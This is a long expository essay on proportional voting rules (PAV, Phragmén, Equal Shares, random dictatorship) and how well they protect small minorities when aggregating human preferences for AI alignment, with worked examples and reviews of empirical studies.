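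Baharav and colleagues' all-comparisons standard has the same weakness. In their Moral Machine data, even the worst-off of 137 equally weighted voters received 111 times its entitlement under every method they tested.

Phragmén raised a version of this objection to Thiele's rule in 1899, and Peters and Skowron retell it with slightly altered numbers. There are five seats, and every voter approves candidate a. In addition, 3,000 voters approve the four candidates of party B, and 1,000 approve the four candidates of party C. Phragmén's rule elects a, three candidates from B and one from C, so the parties split the other four seats in proportion to their voters. PAV elects a and all four candidates from B, because that committee scores 7,850 points and Phragmén's scores 7,750. Phragmén complained that Thiele's method "benefits the larger party at the expense of the smaller one". He thought this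 was a serious flaw because it would discourage parties from agreeing on shared candidates.

The same thing happens in the running example. If the majority wins every dispute, each of its members approves 100 decisions and each minority member approves 50. Switching one dispute to the minority would give its 50 members their 51st approved decision, adding 50/51, or about 0.98 points, to the PAV score. The 950 majority members would each lose their 100th, removing 950/100, or 9.5 points. So PAV gives the minority none of the 50 disputes. The minority would need 338 members, more than a third of the population, to win one.

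Two agreed questions are enough to cause this. With the 50 disputes alone, PAV gives the minority two wins. Adding one agreed question reduces that to one win, and adding a second reduces it to none. Anyone who controls the list could therefore eliminate a 5% minority's wins by adding two questions that everybody answers the same way.

Changing PAV's weights would not solve the problem. Peters and Skowron define another axiom, laminar proportionality, for populations that divide neatly into parties and wings. It requires a committee to include the candidates everyone approves first, then divide the remaining seats in proportion to each party's size. Suppose the two groups in the running example are choosing a list of 90 principles. Both groups approve 50 of the same principles, and each approves 50 more that the other doesn't. The axiom requires all 50 shared principles, plus 38 of the majority's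 and two of the minority's. Phragmén's rule and Equal Shares satisfy this axiom, but PAV doesn't. Peters and Skowron prove that no rule that depends only on how many winners each voter approves can satisfy the axiom, because such a rule treats a winner everyone approves the same as one that only a single group approves.

They describe this as a difference between sharing out power and sharing out welfare. Phragmén's rule and Equal Shares give people similar amounts of influence, whereas PAV is designed to distribute satisfaction fairly. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020), a survey, also treats these as two types of proportionality. Sharing out power is the closer match for a minority that wants its share of the disputes.

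### Why the order of the questions matters

When people choose a whole list at once, Phragmén's rule and Equal Shares first select the items that voters support in common. When people decide questions one at a time, the order of the questions can determine whether the minority wins anything.

Under Equal Shares, each of the 1,000 people has 1 unit to spend, and each of the 100 decisions costs 10. If the agreed questions are decided first, everyone pays 0.01 for each of them and has 0.5 left. The majority has 475 units in total, enough to decide 47 disputes, and the minority has 25, enough for two. Each side is left with 5 units, half the price of the last dispute, so the fallback rule settles it.

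If the disputed questions come first, the majority starts with 950 units and can afford all 50, which cost 500. It wins them all because each of its members pays about 0.011 per question, while each minority member would have to pay 0.2. The minority then spends its money on questions that nobody disputes, covering the full cost of the last two and most of the cost of the one before. If agreed and disputed questions alternate, the minority wins one or two disputes at the very end, when the majority has run out of money.

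Order matters differently under Sequential Phragmén. Each majority win adds 1/950 to the load on every majority member, while a minority win would add 1/50 to the load on every minority member, 19 times as much. So the majority wins the first 19 disputes and the minority wins the 20th (or the 19th, if ties go to the minority). Over 50 disputes, the minority wins two.

An agreed question in the middle of such a run can erase the minority's progress from as many as 19 lost disputes. The question's load goes first to the people who carry the least, so everyone in both groups ends up with the same load. The majority then wins the next dispute because it can spread the new load over 950 people. The minority therefore wins nothing unless at least 19 disputes arrive in a row. If the 100 questions come in random order, the chance of that is less than 1 in 80,000.

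| Order of the questions | Disputes won under PAV | Under Equal Shares | Under Sequential Phragmén |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agreed questions, then all disputes | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| All disputes, then all agreed questions | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Alternating | 0 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Disputes only | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The offline version of Equal Shares looks at all the questions beforehand and settles the cheapest ones first. Questions everyone agrees on are always the cheapest, so the minority wins its two disputed questions whatever the original order. Of these methods, it comes closest to a proportional outcome on the full list of 100 questions, but a developer could use it only for a fixed list, not for questions that arrive while the system is in use.

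### Applying a rule to the disputes alone

The last row of the table suggests a simple remedy, which is to set aside the agreed questions. The minority is 5% of the people, and its members agree with each other on all 50 disputed questions, so its claim is 2.5 questions, which the axioms round down to a guarantee of 2. That is 4% of the disputes, slightly more than the 3.3% it gets from honest preference averaging. With 100 disputes, it would get exactly 5.

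A 1% minority gains nothing from this. Its proportional share of 50 disputes is 0.5, which rounds down to zero, and all three rules give it none. Honest averaging would have given it about 0.3 of a dispute, so an unproportional method can do slightly better than a proportional one for groups this small.

The rules also don't determine which disputes the minority wins. Under PAV, the total score is the same whichever two of the 50 disputes the minority wins, so a tie-breaking rule picks the two, regardless of which matter most to the minority.

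With more than two groups, it is hard to say which questions to remove. Suppose there are two minorities of 50 people each. The first disagrees with everyone else on questions 1 to 50, and the second disagrees with everyone else on questions 51 to 100. Every question is in dispute, so none would be set aside. But each minority wins the 50 questions that the other loses, which is more than the 5 it is entitled to, and PAV gives neither minority any of the questions it disputes. To protect them, the developer would have to run the rule separately on each minority's disputed questions. That requires identifying the groups, which the axioms were supposed to make unnecessary.

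### Divided groups and connected questions

The theorems guarantee representation only to groups whose members agree with one another. Under PJR and EJR, a group is entitled to one decision if its size multiplied by the number of questions on which it agrees is at least the size of the population. Fifty people out of 1,000 therefore need to agree on at least 20 questions.

This is hard to achieve, because a single dissenter breaks the agreement. Suppose each of the 50 departs from the group's usual answer on one question in ten, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 agree on a given question is then 0.9 to the power 50, or about 0.5%, so on average they agree on about half a question out of 100. Smaller subgroups agree more often, but they have fewer people. A typical subgroup of ten agrees on about 35 questions, and 10 × 35 is only 350, far below the 1,000 needed for one decision.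 So these axioms don't guarantee any decisions to a group whose members each give its usual answer nine times out of ten, even though such a group would usually be called "united". The rules may still give its members some wins, because they work from individual votes.

The sequence model also assumes that the questions are independent, though Chandak, Goel and Peters acknowledge that in many applications they are not fully separable. Suppose one question is whether an AI system should discuss a certain religious practice at all, and two others are about the wording it should use. A minority that wins both questions about wording gains nothing if the majority has already decided that the system won't discuss the practice. Chandak, Goel and Peters point out that when decisions come one at a time, people can adjust their later votes to earlier decisions. The minority could then save its influence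 for questions that still matter, which it can't do if the developer collects all the votes beforehand.

### Gaining by hiding agreement

Decisions that a group agrees with count toward its proportional share, so its members have a reason to hide their agreement. Peters gives an example for PAV with three seats and five voters. Three voters approve a, b and c, and two approve a, b and d. PAV elects a, b and c. If one of the last two voters pretends to approve only d, a and b still have enough support to win, and PAV elects a, b and d, which are that voter's three real choices.

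In the running example, the minority could do the same with the 50 agreed questions. If its members approved nothing on those questions, the majority's votes would still settle them the way everyone wants. PAV would count the minority as having won nothing so far and would give it five disputes, twice its proportional share, compared with none under honest voting. Nine people hiding their agreement would be enough to win the minority one dispute. The same tactic wins five disputes under Sequential Phragmén when agreed and disputed questions alternate. The tactic becomes risky if the majority copies it, since a question that everyone pretends not to care about could go either way.

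A cleverer proportional rule would not remove the problem. Peters proved that no rule for choosing a list can meet all three of these conditions:

- **Proportionality.** Suppose any two voters approve either exactly the same candidates or none in common. If at least n/k voters approve one candidate and nobody else, that candidate wins a seat.
- **Strategyproofness.** No voter can, by leaving approved candidates off their ballot, keep all the approved winners they had and gain another.
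- **Weak efficiency.** A candidate whom nobody approves never wins a seat, as long as enough other candidates have some support.

These demands are mild, because the proportionality condition is weaker than JR and the strategyproofness condition rules out only one kind of lie. The theorem holds when there are at least three seats, more candidates than seats, and a number of voters that is a multiple of the number of seats. It therefore covers 1,000 people choosing 40 principles from a longer list. Peters added weak efficiency in 2020 after readers found a gap in the original proof.

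The proof starts from the smallest case, with three voters, four candidates and three seats. A computer search found that no rule works there, and Peters turned the result into a proof that people can check by hand. It changes one ballot at a time, with each step forcing the rule's next outcome, until a voter can gain by lying. Further steps extend the result to larger elections.

For some small elections in which the voters don't divide evenly among the seats, the computer search found rules that satisfy the conditions. But if the proportionality condition is made slightly stronger, so that any such group larger than n/(k + 1) gets a seat, no rule can satisfy the conditions when there are at least k² voters, which is 9,025 people for 95 principles.

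The theorem does not rule out plain approval voting, because that rule is not proportional. Nor does it apply to random dictatorship, because it covers only rules that return one definite list for each set of ballots.

### Is a principle like a seat?

Applying these theorems to a constitution means treating each principle as a seat. This works for counting the principles a group secures, but the count is a poor measure of how often the group gets the outcome it wants.

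A rule can meet the guarantee without including any principle that only the minority supports. Suppose the two groups in the running example are filling a 40-principle constitution and have 50 principles in common. All three rules then fill all 40 places with shared principles. The minority has a claim to two principles it approves of and gets 40, but neither group gets a principle that only it supports.

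Principles can also contradict one another. Opposing candidates can both hold seats in a parliament, but an AI can't fully follow both a principle in favour of satirising religion and a principle against it. Voters may therefore care as much about keeping a principle out as about getting one in. Kraiczy, Papasotiropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes*, study rules for elections in which people can vote against items as well as for them, and mention the 2023 consultation on Claude's principles as an example.

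In one paper's opening example, 100 voters fill ten seats. Sixty of them approve 17 candidates. The other 40 oppose seven of those candidates and are neutral about the other ten. The 40 approve ten different candidates, about whom the 60 are neutral. The 40 could reasonably claim four seats, but if the rule also keeps out the seven candidates they oppose, they have arguably already used some of their influence.

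Kraiczy and colleagues develop both views. If keeping out a disliked item counts as a win, a version of PAV gives a group with a claim to ℓ outcomes an average of nearly ℓ − 1.5, and they show that PAV cannot avoid the loss of 1.5. This loss is small for a group with a claim to 40 outcomes, but it is most of the claim for a group with 2. Voters can also waste influence on blocking items that never had a chance of winning.

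On the other view, blocking doesn't reduce a group's claim to seats, but an item needs more support to be selected if it has opponents. This suits a group when everyone else is indifferent to what it wants, but it offers little to the minority in the running example, because the other 95% oppose everything it wants in the disputes.

Every seat in a parliament carries one vote, but principles differ greatly in scope. A principle about respect could affect most conversations, while one about a particular ritual might affect one in a million. People also consider some principles more important than others. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a language model trained with an 11-article charter, reports a survey in which people ranked the articles. The article on knowledge and reasoning ranked first by a wide margin. The article on resolving conflicts between values was among those ranked lower,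 but a minority might gain more from influencing it than any other article, because it affects what happens when two articles conflict.

A group's influence also depends on how the developer uses the charter. For controversial issues, *Apertus* used another language model to score each response from 1 to 9 for how well it followed the charter as a whole. Because there is only one score, the judging model in effect decides how much each article counts. A group that gets one article in 11 into the charter could therefore have much more or much less than one-eleventh of the influence, and nobody could tell which by reading the charter.

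*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) suggests treating principles as voters, which would make them behave more like seats in a parliament. The system would learn to rate responses by each principle separately and then combine the ratings. But if it combined them by majority vote, two minority principles out of 40 would lose whenever the other 38 opposed them, as two members of a parliament would. A proportional list of principles gives the minority a proportional number of votes, but the rule for combining those votes must also be proportional to give the minority a proportional say.

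Alternatively, the developer could draw one principle at random for each comparison during training. If two of the 40 principles came from the minority and all the principles were equally relevant, those two would decide 5% of the comparisons. The developer would then train a reward model on all the comparisons, and the minority's 5% share would shrink again if the developer optimised hard against that model.

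## Tests of proportional methods on AI decisions and text

Proportional rules might do much better in practice than their theorems guarantee. Researchers have tested them on dilemmas for self-driving cars, simulated votes and real ballots. Others have adapted the same ideas to summaries of public opinion, chatbot answers and reward models. In the voting tests, the people who fared worst under majority rule usually did better under proportional rules. But the smallest minority built into those tests was 20%, and the methods for text protect a 5% group only if the text has enough room for its views.

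### Countries as voters

In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters used the Moral Machine data to compare two ways of automating decisions. One trains a single model on everybody's answers and follows its choices. The other trains many models and combines their votes with a proportional rule.

Each visitor made only about 13 comparisons, too few to train a good individual model, so the researchers treated each country as one voter. They trained a separate model on the pooled answers from each of the 197 countries with more than 100 comparisons. Chandak, Goel and Peters report an average of about 200 comparisons per country. They trained the single combined model on 100 comparisons from each country, so every country had equal weight.

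Each run had 100 rounds with 100 options per round. When the researchers drew the options at random, the countries mostly agreed, and nearly all the rules performed alike. So for the main test, they drew each round's options from the 500, out of a pool of 240,000, that the country models ranked most differently. Each country approved only its favourite option.

The combined model used equal amounts of data from every country, but it behaved much more like a majority vote than a proportional blend of their views. It picked the same option as a plurality vote in 84% of rounds, or 87% in a later version of the test. In that later version, it agreed with the proportional rules in only 61% to 76% of rounds.

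The table gives averages over 1,000 runs. Satisfaction is the share of rounds in which a country approved the winning option. The Gini coefficient measures how unequally satisfaction is spread, where 0 means all countries are equally satisfied.

| How the system decides | Average satisfaction | Satisfaction at the 25th percentile | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined model | 83% | 36% | 0.17 |
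| Most approvals wins | 83% | 36% | 0.16 |
| PAV | 76% | 39% | 0.15 |
| Sequential Phragmén | 75% | 38% | 0.15 |
| Equal Shares | 74% | 37% | 0.15 |
| Countries take turns to choose | 48% | 21% | 0.18 |

The proportional rules' Gini coefficients were only slightly lower, at 0.15 against 0.17, though Chandak, Goel and Peters call them "much smaller". PAV gave the badly served countries about three more rounds in 100, a small gain compared with the seven that the average country lost. Taking turns, with one country choosing the winner of each round, did worst on all three measures, presumably because it misses options that many countries could have agreed on.

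The test also provides little evidence about minorities of people. If 5% of the people in every country held a distinct view, each country's model would have combined their views with everyone else's before the voting began, and a proportional rule can't represent a view that is missing from every vote. Countries also had equal votes regardless of population, so the results were proportional to the number of countries, not the number of people.

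A bloc of ten countries would be about 5% of the voters, but the choice of options worked against blocs that small. If ten countries rank an option last and all the others rank it first, the option's rankings vary only about a fifth as much as they would in an even split. The 500 most divisive options therefore probably split the countries into large groups.

### A 20% minority and real ballots

For a test with known groups, the researchers placed simulated voters and options on a square. Each voter approved the nearest option and any others up to 1.5 times as far away. In one version, 20 voters decided 50 questions with 20 options each. Sixteen of the voters were clustered near one corner and four near the opposite corner.

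They also used anonymised ballots from the 2020 and 2022 general elections in 15 counties in California and Colorado. American voters often decide dozens of contests on one ballot, from federal offices to local measures, so the records show how the same people voted on many questions. In Shasta County, California, the average district had 32 contests and 1,682 voters. The researchers treated each race for several board seats as a race for one seat.

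| Test | Rule | Average satisfaction | Satisfaction at the 25th percentile | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated voters, 20% minority | Most approvals wins | 71% | 13% | 0.25 |
| | PAV | 63% | 28% | 0.17 |
| | Sequential Phragmén | 61% | 26% | 0.18 |
| | Equal Shares | 60% | 25% | 0.19 |
| Shasta County ballots | Most approvals wins | 60% | 25% | 0.22 |
| | PAV | 58% | 34% | 0.16 |
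| | Sequential Phragmén | 55% | 34% | 0.14 |
| | Equal Shares | 57% | 31% | 0.18 |
| Colorado ballots | Most approvals wins | 58% | 24% | 0.24 |
| | PAV | 57% | 29% | 0.20 |
| | Sequential Phragmén | 54% | 30% | 0.17 |
| | Equal Shares | 55% | 28% | 0.21 |

The ballot results give the strongest support for proportional rules. In Shasta County, PAV raised satisfaction at the 25th percentile by nine percentage points and lowered the average by only two. In Colorado, it raised the 25th percentile by five points and lowered the average by one. Real voters often split their support in ways that allow compromise, whereas the two simulated clusters had almost nothing in common, so every gain for one was a loss for the other.

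The figures in the percentile column for the simulated voters look more like averages for the worst-off quarter than values for the voter at the 25th percentile. With a 20% minority, that voter belongs to the majority, and a majority member is unlikely to have been satisfied only 13% of the time when the overall average was 71%. The worst-off quarter here would be the four minority members and one other voter. If so, the minority won almost nothing when the option with the most approvals won, and close to its proportional fifth under PAV.

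A researcher would learn little about a 5% minority from any of these measures. In the running example, the Gini coefficient is 0.024 under majority rule and 0.022 under a proportional outcome, which gives the minority 2.5 wins. Satisfaction at the 25th percentile falls from 100% to 97.5%, because the person at that percentile is in the majority. Average satisfaction in the worst-off quarter also falls, from 90% to 88.5%, because four-fifths of that quarter are majority members. A researcher using these statistics could easily conclude that giving the minority its share had made things worse.

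The satisfaction of the single worst-off voter would be a better guide to how small groups fare. Chandak, Goel and Peters did not report it because it was often zero.

Peters has also proposed proportional rules for training the preference models used in RLHF and for mixing the outputs of several generative models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a rule for mixing outputs could treat each token as a separate decision. But a 5% minority that controlled one token in 20 might have no influence on the meaning of the text. Dividing up whole statements between groups makes more sense for text.

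### Writing a proportional set of statements

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to turn many people's written opinions into a short list of statements, called a slate. Polis can only select from statements participants submitted, but this method can write new ones that express views several people share.

The language model has two jobs. It predicts how highly each person would rate a statement, and it writes statements that a given number of people would all rate highly. If n people are to share k statements, the method repeats three steps:

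1. Find the statement that does best for some n/k of the remaining people, judged by the lowest rating any of them would give it.
2. Add that statement to the slate.
3. Set those n/k people aside as represented, and continue with the rest.

Fish and colleagues prove that this satisfies a standard called balanced justified representation, provided the language model does both jobs perfectly. The standard requires matching each person to one statement, with equal numbers of people per statement. If at least n/k people would all rate some statement 5 or higher, at least one of them must be matched to a statement they would also rate 5 or higher. The same must hold for every other rating level and for any statement that anyone could write.

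The ratings partly solve the problem that agreement causes for small groups under approval voting. Each statement expresses a whole viewpoint, and each person rates how well it captures their own. A group that would give a bland consensus statement 3 out of 6 and its own statement 6 still has a claim to a statement it rates 6. Fish and colleagues say that spreading people's claims over several partial statements would have led to slates of vague, inoffensive statements.

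The minimum group size still depends on the length of the slate. With five statements, a group needs 20% of the participants, or 200 people in the running example. The minority of 50 would need a slate of 20 statements, and a 1% minority would need 100.

In August 2024 the researchers tried the method on opinions about abortion. They surveyed 100 US residents and produced five statements: three clearly in favour of abortion rights, one clearly against, and one expressing unease about abortion but support for legal access in cases of special hardship. Another 100 residents then rated the statements. The researchers matched 20 of these raters to each statement to maximise the average rating, and 84 of the 100 thought their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Only one person rated their match below "well".

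Simply asking the same language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, for five representative statements worked nearly as well. With those statements, 78 people gave one of the top two ratings and three rated their match below "well". So the proportional method made people feel modestly better represented, and it also came closer to meeting the formal standard.

The researchers' check of that standard incidentally found a 5% minority. They looked for the largest group whose members all rated a statement from the simpler slate at or above a given level and their own matches below it. It had five members, who all said that a statement calling for abortion to be a crime in all cases captured their view "exceptionally". None of them gave their own match that rating, although some may have come close. Because the standard protects only groups of 20 or more, the slate could leave this view out without violating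 it.

An earlier trial by Fish and colleagues covered a topic closer to AI values, namely how far chatbots should adapt to their users. It used hundreds of participants' views and again produced five statements.

### When the predictions are wrong

Participants never see most of the statements the method considers, so its results depend on how well the language model predicts their ratings. To test this, Fish and colleagues had each person's ratings of five example statements. They hid one rating per person and asked GPT-4o to predict it. On a seven-point scale, the predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two hidden ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time.

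The sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), shows how such errors weaken the guarantee. If the model writes perfect statements but its predicted ratings are off by up to one point, a large enough group may still end up two points below the rating it could have had. If the model's statements attract only 80% of the support that the best possible ones would, a group has to be 1.25 times as large (1/0.8) to qualify for the guarantee. In the running example, that would raise the threshold on a 20-statement slate from 50 people to 63, and the minority would lose its guarantee. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no method facing the same errors can do much better.

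The guarantee also depends on the largest error. Even with an average error of 0.93, predictions could be much worse for a few people, who could all belong to the same small group. Boehmer and colleagues warn that language models may favour certain viewpoints by mispredicting some people's opinions or writing too few statements that reflect them.

The balanced standard replaces the fixed number of statements with a word limit. Each group controls a share of the words equal to its share of the people, and can use it for one long statement or several short ones. No group gets more or less than its share. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, ordinary justified representation would accept a slate that gave the two opinions equal space, while the balanced standard gives nine-tenths of the space to the nine.

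A small group's share of the words may be too short to say much. Three of the four tests used 80 people's reviews of medicines and a limit of 160 words, or two per person. A group making up 5% of the people would have had four members and eight words. The other test used 41 people's suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, and a limit of 164 words, or four per person.

The researchers looked for violations, meaning alternative statements that a large enough group would have preferred. They found violations in 5% to 19% of the alternatives they sampled, compared with 13% to 68% for four simpler methods. The proportional method also had the highest average ratings in all four tests.

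GPT-4o supplied the ratings for this check, and no reviewers or residents took part. It used a different and more expensive procedure from the one that had helped write the slates. The two procedures' ratings had a fairly low correlation, which makes the check more independent but also means that at least one procedure was a poor guide to what people thought.

Covering smaller groups also makes the language model's task harder. When there are too many opinions for the model to read at once, the method can work from random samples. In the proof by Fish and colleagues, the sample size grows with the fourth power of the number of statements. Going from five statements to 20, to cover a 5% group, therefore makes the sample more than 256 times as large. Samples of this size are sufficient, but much smaller ones might work in practice.

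For high-stakes uses, Fish and colleagues suggest letting participants vote on one another's statements as well as on the finished slate. Organisers would adopt the slate only if no participant's statement revealed a violation. This check would catch many prediction errors, but it would not lower the minimum group size.

A slate can contain statements that contradict each other, so it describes a disagreement without settling it. In the running example, the minority could get its full 5% of the text while the AI system followed the majority on all 50 disputes. Boehmer and colleagues say that their method should at most inform decisions. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, also warn against treating such summaries as binding. They argue that the collective will has no single true form for an algorithm to find, and that summaries should instead help people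 reflect on their own views and recognise those of others.

### Consulting simulated people

In 2026, Milli and colleagues proposed simulation-augmented generation, or SAGE, to make a chatbot's answers more representative. Kraiczy and colleagues describe how it would handle a question about mandatory military service. The system would first choose a relevant population, such as the people of the user's country. It would then ask simulations of particular individuals what matters most to them and combine their replies into one answer.

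Boehmer and colleagues' method would be too slow for this, since it took 31 to 65 minutes to write each slate. Kraiczy and colleagues instead select a few simulated people from a pool. In the simplest version of their method, the system already has everyone's simulated reply and the value each person in the pool would place on each reply.

As in Equal Shares, people have equal budgets of virtual money to buy places on the slate. At first they support only the replies they value most. The method then gradually lowers how highly they must value a reply to support it, until the supporters of one reply can together afford a place for it.

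Kraiczy and colleagues prove that the resulting slate satisfies a version of PJR. If a group has at least ℓ × n/k members, where n is the size of the pool and k the number of places, and they would all value the same reply left off the slate at t or more, then at least ℓ replies on the slate must be worth t or more to someone in the group. This holds even if the members agree on nothing else. A group just large enough for one place is therefore guaranteed at least one such reply.

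They also prove that a fairly small random pool can approximately represent a whole country. The required pool size grows only with the logarithm of the population, but the guarantee is then somewhat looser about how large a group has to be and how well the slate serves it.

Small groups could lose the most from that slack. With a pool of 1,000 and 20 places, a group needs 50 members in the pool. A minority that is exactly 5% of the country would have that many in only about half of random pools. With 25 places it would need 40, and about 94% of pools would have enough. The developer could also reserve 5% of the pool for the minority, but would have to identify it first.

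Errors in the simulations are harder to fix. Suppose the pool contains exactly 50 minority members, and the simulations of five of them move towards the majority's view. The system would find only 45 people who shared the minority's view, too few for a guaranteed place among 20. If the training data contain little text by people like them, all 50 simulations might err in the same direction. A larger pool would reduce the effects of chance but wouldn't correct a bias that the simulations share.

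Kraiczy and colleagues tested their selection method on political questions and on requests for personal advice from Reddit. It met the proportionality standard more often than random selection or a standard clustering method did. But they had no data on how much real people valued the replies, so they could measure only how well the slate represented the other simulations, and this would not have revealed an error that affected a whole group. They acknowledge that the quality of representation depends on how closely the simulations match the people.

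They also leave the last step, combining the chosen replies into one answer, to future work. That step could leave out a minority's view even if one of 20 chosen replies expressed it.

### A set of reward models in place of one

Halpern and colleagues say that a single reward model collapses conflicting judgments into one collective preference. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes training a set of reward models whose disagreements match those of the population. If 95% of people prefer response A to response B, reward models with 95% of the total weight should score A higher. The paper calls such a set pairwise calibrated. Developers don't need to know who made each comparison or which groups exist.

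In the running example, two reward models would be enough, one with a weight of 95% that matched the majority and one with a weight of 5% that matched the minority. If all reward models had to be weighted equally, representing the 5% minority would take 20 of them, and representing a 1% minority would take 100.

The paper proves that a number of reward models proportional to 1/ε is enough to keep the average calibration error down to ε. But a set of models can have a low average error and still leave out a small minority entirely. A set without the 5% minority would be wrong by five percentage points on the disputed questions and by nothing on the rest, for an average error of 0.025. For a 1% minority, the average error would be 0.005. If the developer averages the squared errors instead, the figures are only 0.00125 and 0.00005.

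Another of the paper's theorems makes this more likely, because it shows that a set can stay nearly calibrated without including extreme outlier preferences. That is useful if the outliers are careless or malicious annotators. But a very small group whose values differ sharply from everyone else's could look much the same in the data, and the theorem implies that a developer could leave the group out with little effect on the score.

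Calibration also doesn't show who disagrees with whom. Suppose annotators split 95 to 5 on each of the 50 disputed questions. The same 5% might be in the minority every time, or a different 5% might be in the minority on each question. Because the splits are identical, both populations could have the same calibrated set of reward models, including one with a weight of 5% that takes the minority side on every question. In the second population, that reward model would represent a combination of views that nobody held.

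When the minority is a real group, though, a calibrated set of reward models can prevent the loss that comes from optimising hard against a single pooled one. The developer trains a separate version of the AI system on each reward model, then picks a version at random for each answer, using the weights as probabilities. The minority's version answers 5% of the time, no matter how hard the developer optimised it, so the minority wins 2.5 of its 50 disputes on average.

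## Random dictatorship and its use in AI systems

Picking one of several reward models at random for each answer is a form of random dictatorship, with models in place of people. In the original rule, everyone fills in a ballot, an organiser draws one at random, and the option at the top of that ballot wins. In the running example, 50 of the 1,000 ballots come from the minority, so its favourite wins 5% of the time, however far its values are from the majority's. Nobody gains by lying, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and its owner would then want their true favourite at the top.

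Feffer and colleagues conclude that random dictatorship solves all the problems they found with averaging. But economists have known about the rule for half a century and have mostly been unenthusiastic. The comparisons that AI developers usually collect also don't contain enough information to carry it out.

### Gibbard's theorem

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studied rules in which people rank the options, without ties, and the rankings determine each option's probability of winning. Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule of this kind is a lottery over two types of rule: those in which only one person's ballot has any effect, and those in which only two fixed options can ever win. For example, drawing two options from a hat and holding a majority vote between them is a lottery over rules of the second type.

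That vote is flawed because everyone might rank both options below a third. If there are at least three options, and the rule must never choose one that everyone ranks below another, only lotteries over dictators remain. Gibbard credits this corollary to Hugo Sonnenschein. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) adds that the only one of these lotteries that treats everyone equally is the one that gives each person the same chance.

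Gibbard didn't recommend this. In the paper, he calls drawing a ballot from a hat "unattractive" and all such lotteries "grossly defective" as ways for a community to decide.

The theorem doesn't cover questions with only two possible answers, like those in the running example. An ordinary majority vote is also strategyproof for these questions. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a broader result for systems that choose between two responses at a time. If people's preferences are weighted sums of features, nobody gains by lying when the developer settles each question by a voting rule under which an extra vote never hurts the side it supports. Many rules meet this condition, but random dictatorship stands out because each side's chance of winning always equals its share of the votes.

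Gibbard's theorem also assumes that nobody is indifferent between options, but many people have no opinion on many questions about AI. *Rolling the Dice* (Brandt 2017) describes the usual extension, random serial dictatorship. The organiser puts everyone in a random order, and each person in turn narrows the options to their favourites among those left. This can help a small group on questions that few others care about. If 855 of the 950 majority members are indifferent about how an AI system describes a religious practice, the first person in the order with an opinion decides. The 50 minority members then get their way with probability 50/145, or 34%, without having to exaggerate how much they care.

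Strategyproofness protects against lying, but not against extra ballots. If the minority could register 50 fake participants, its share would rise from 5% to 9.5%.

### One draw or many

As with the 50 disputes in the running example, how many questions the minority wins depends on whether the developer draws one person for the whole system or a new person for each question. The table compares the two methods for a minority of 2% and 1,000 disputed questions. It also includes two methods in between. One draws a person for each of 50 topics, with 20 questions per topic. The other is a rota in which 1,000 people, in random order, each decide one question.

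| How the developer draws | Average number of minority wins | Standard deviation | Chance that the minority wins nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once for the whole system | 20 | 140 | 98% |
| Once per topic | 20 | 19.8 | 36% |
| Once per question | 20 | 4.4 | About 1 in 600 million |
| Rota | 20 | 0 | 0% |

With a draw for each question, the minority usually wins between 11 and 29 disputes. With a single draw, the outcome is proportional only when averaged over all the systems the draw could have produced, and the developer builds just one of them. The rota fixes the number of disputes the minority wins and leaves only the choice of questions to chance. It can do this exactly only if the developer has a list of the disputed questions in advance.

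Drawing a new person at random for each question requires knowing what each person would say about questions they have never seen. Wojtowicz and colleagues mention the direct solution of training a small add-on to the model for each person and switching between the add-ons at random. That would be expensive with thousands of participants, and most would have given too few answers to train an add-on well.

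### Replacing the lottery with one model

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a developer may not need separate models. They describe a system by its impact, meaning how much of each feature, such as humour, it delivers on average compared with choosing at random. The construction has four steps:

1. Estimate each person's weights on the features.
2. Work out the impact if every question went that person's way.
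3. Average these ideal impacts over everyone.
4. Find a single set of weights for a model whose probabilistic answers deliver that average.

The model then leaves every person as well off, in expectation, as the lottery would. This relies on the same assumption about welfare as the random-annotator result. The construction resembles preference averaging, but it averages the results people want rather than their weights. A person with a longer value vector gets no extra influence, because doubling all of someone's weights would not change their choices.

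The fourth step is possible whenever the target is inside the limit of what any system could deliver. Each impact inside that limit corresponds to exactly one set of weights, apart from differences that never affect an answer. At the limit, for example when everyone agrees about everything, the model would have to answer with complete certainty. No finite weights achieve that, but the developer can get as close as they like by using large enough weights.

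The other conditions are harder to meet. Like the random-annotator result, the construction needs a known mix of questions, and it needs features that capture people's preferences. The developer must also fix each person's chance in the lottery before seeing any answers, or people could gain influence by changing what they report.

Finally, the model has to keep answering probabilistically. In the satire example, the construction produces the two-weight model described earlier. If an engineer set that model to always pick the higher-scoring draft, the minority's share of disputes would fall from 9.3% to 3.3% without any change to the weights.

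### When a few people care intensely

Random dictatorship gives everyone equal weight, however strongly they care about the outcome. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, for some sets of preferences, it can therefore deliver an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total welfare. They measure welfare as the gain over choosing an option at random.

Suppose each of the 950 majority members slightly dislikes respectful satire (a weight of −1), and each of the 50 minority members cares intensely about respect (a weight of 19). Everyone also puts a weight of 0.1 on correct spelling. The groups' interests in respect cancel exactly, because 950 × 1 equals 50 × 19, so total welfare is highest if the system ignores respect and always picks the better-spelled draft.

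But whoever the organiser draws will decide almost entirely on respect. If drafts differ equally in every direction, random dictatorship achieves about 9.5% of the best possible total. That falls to about 1% if everyone's weight on spelling is 0.01 instead. The distribution is also very unequal. Each majority member gains 0.9 points and each minority member loses 17, on a scale where a majority member who always got their way would gain about 1.

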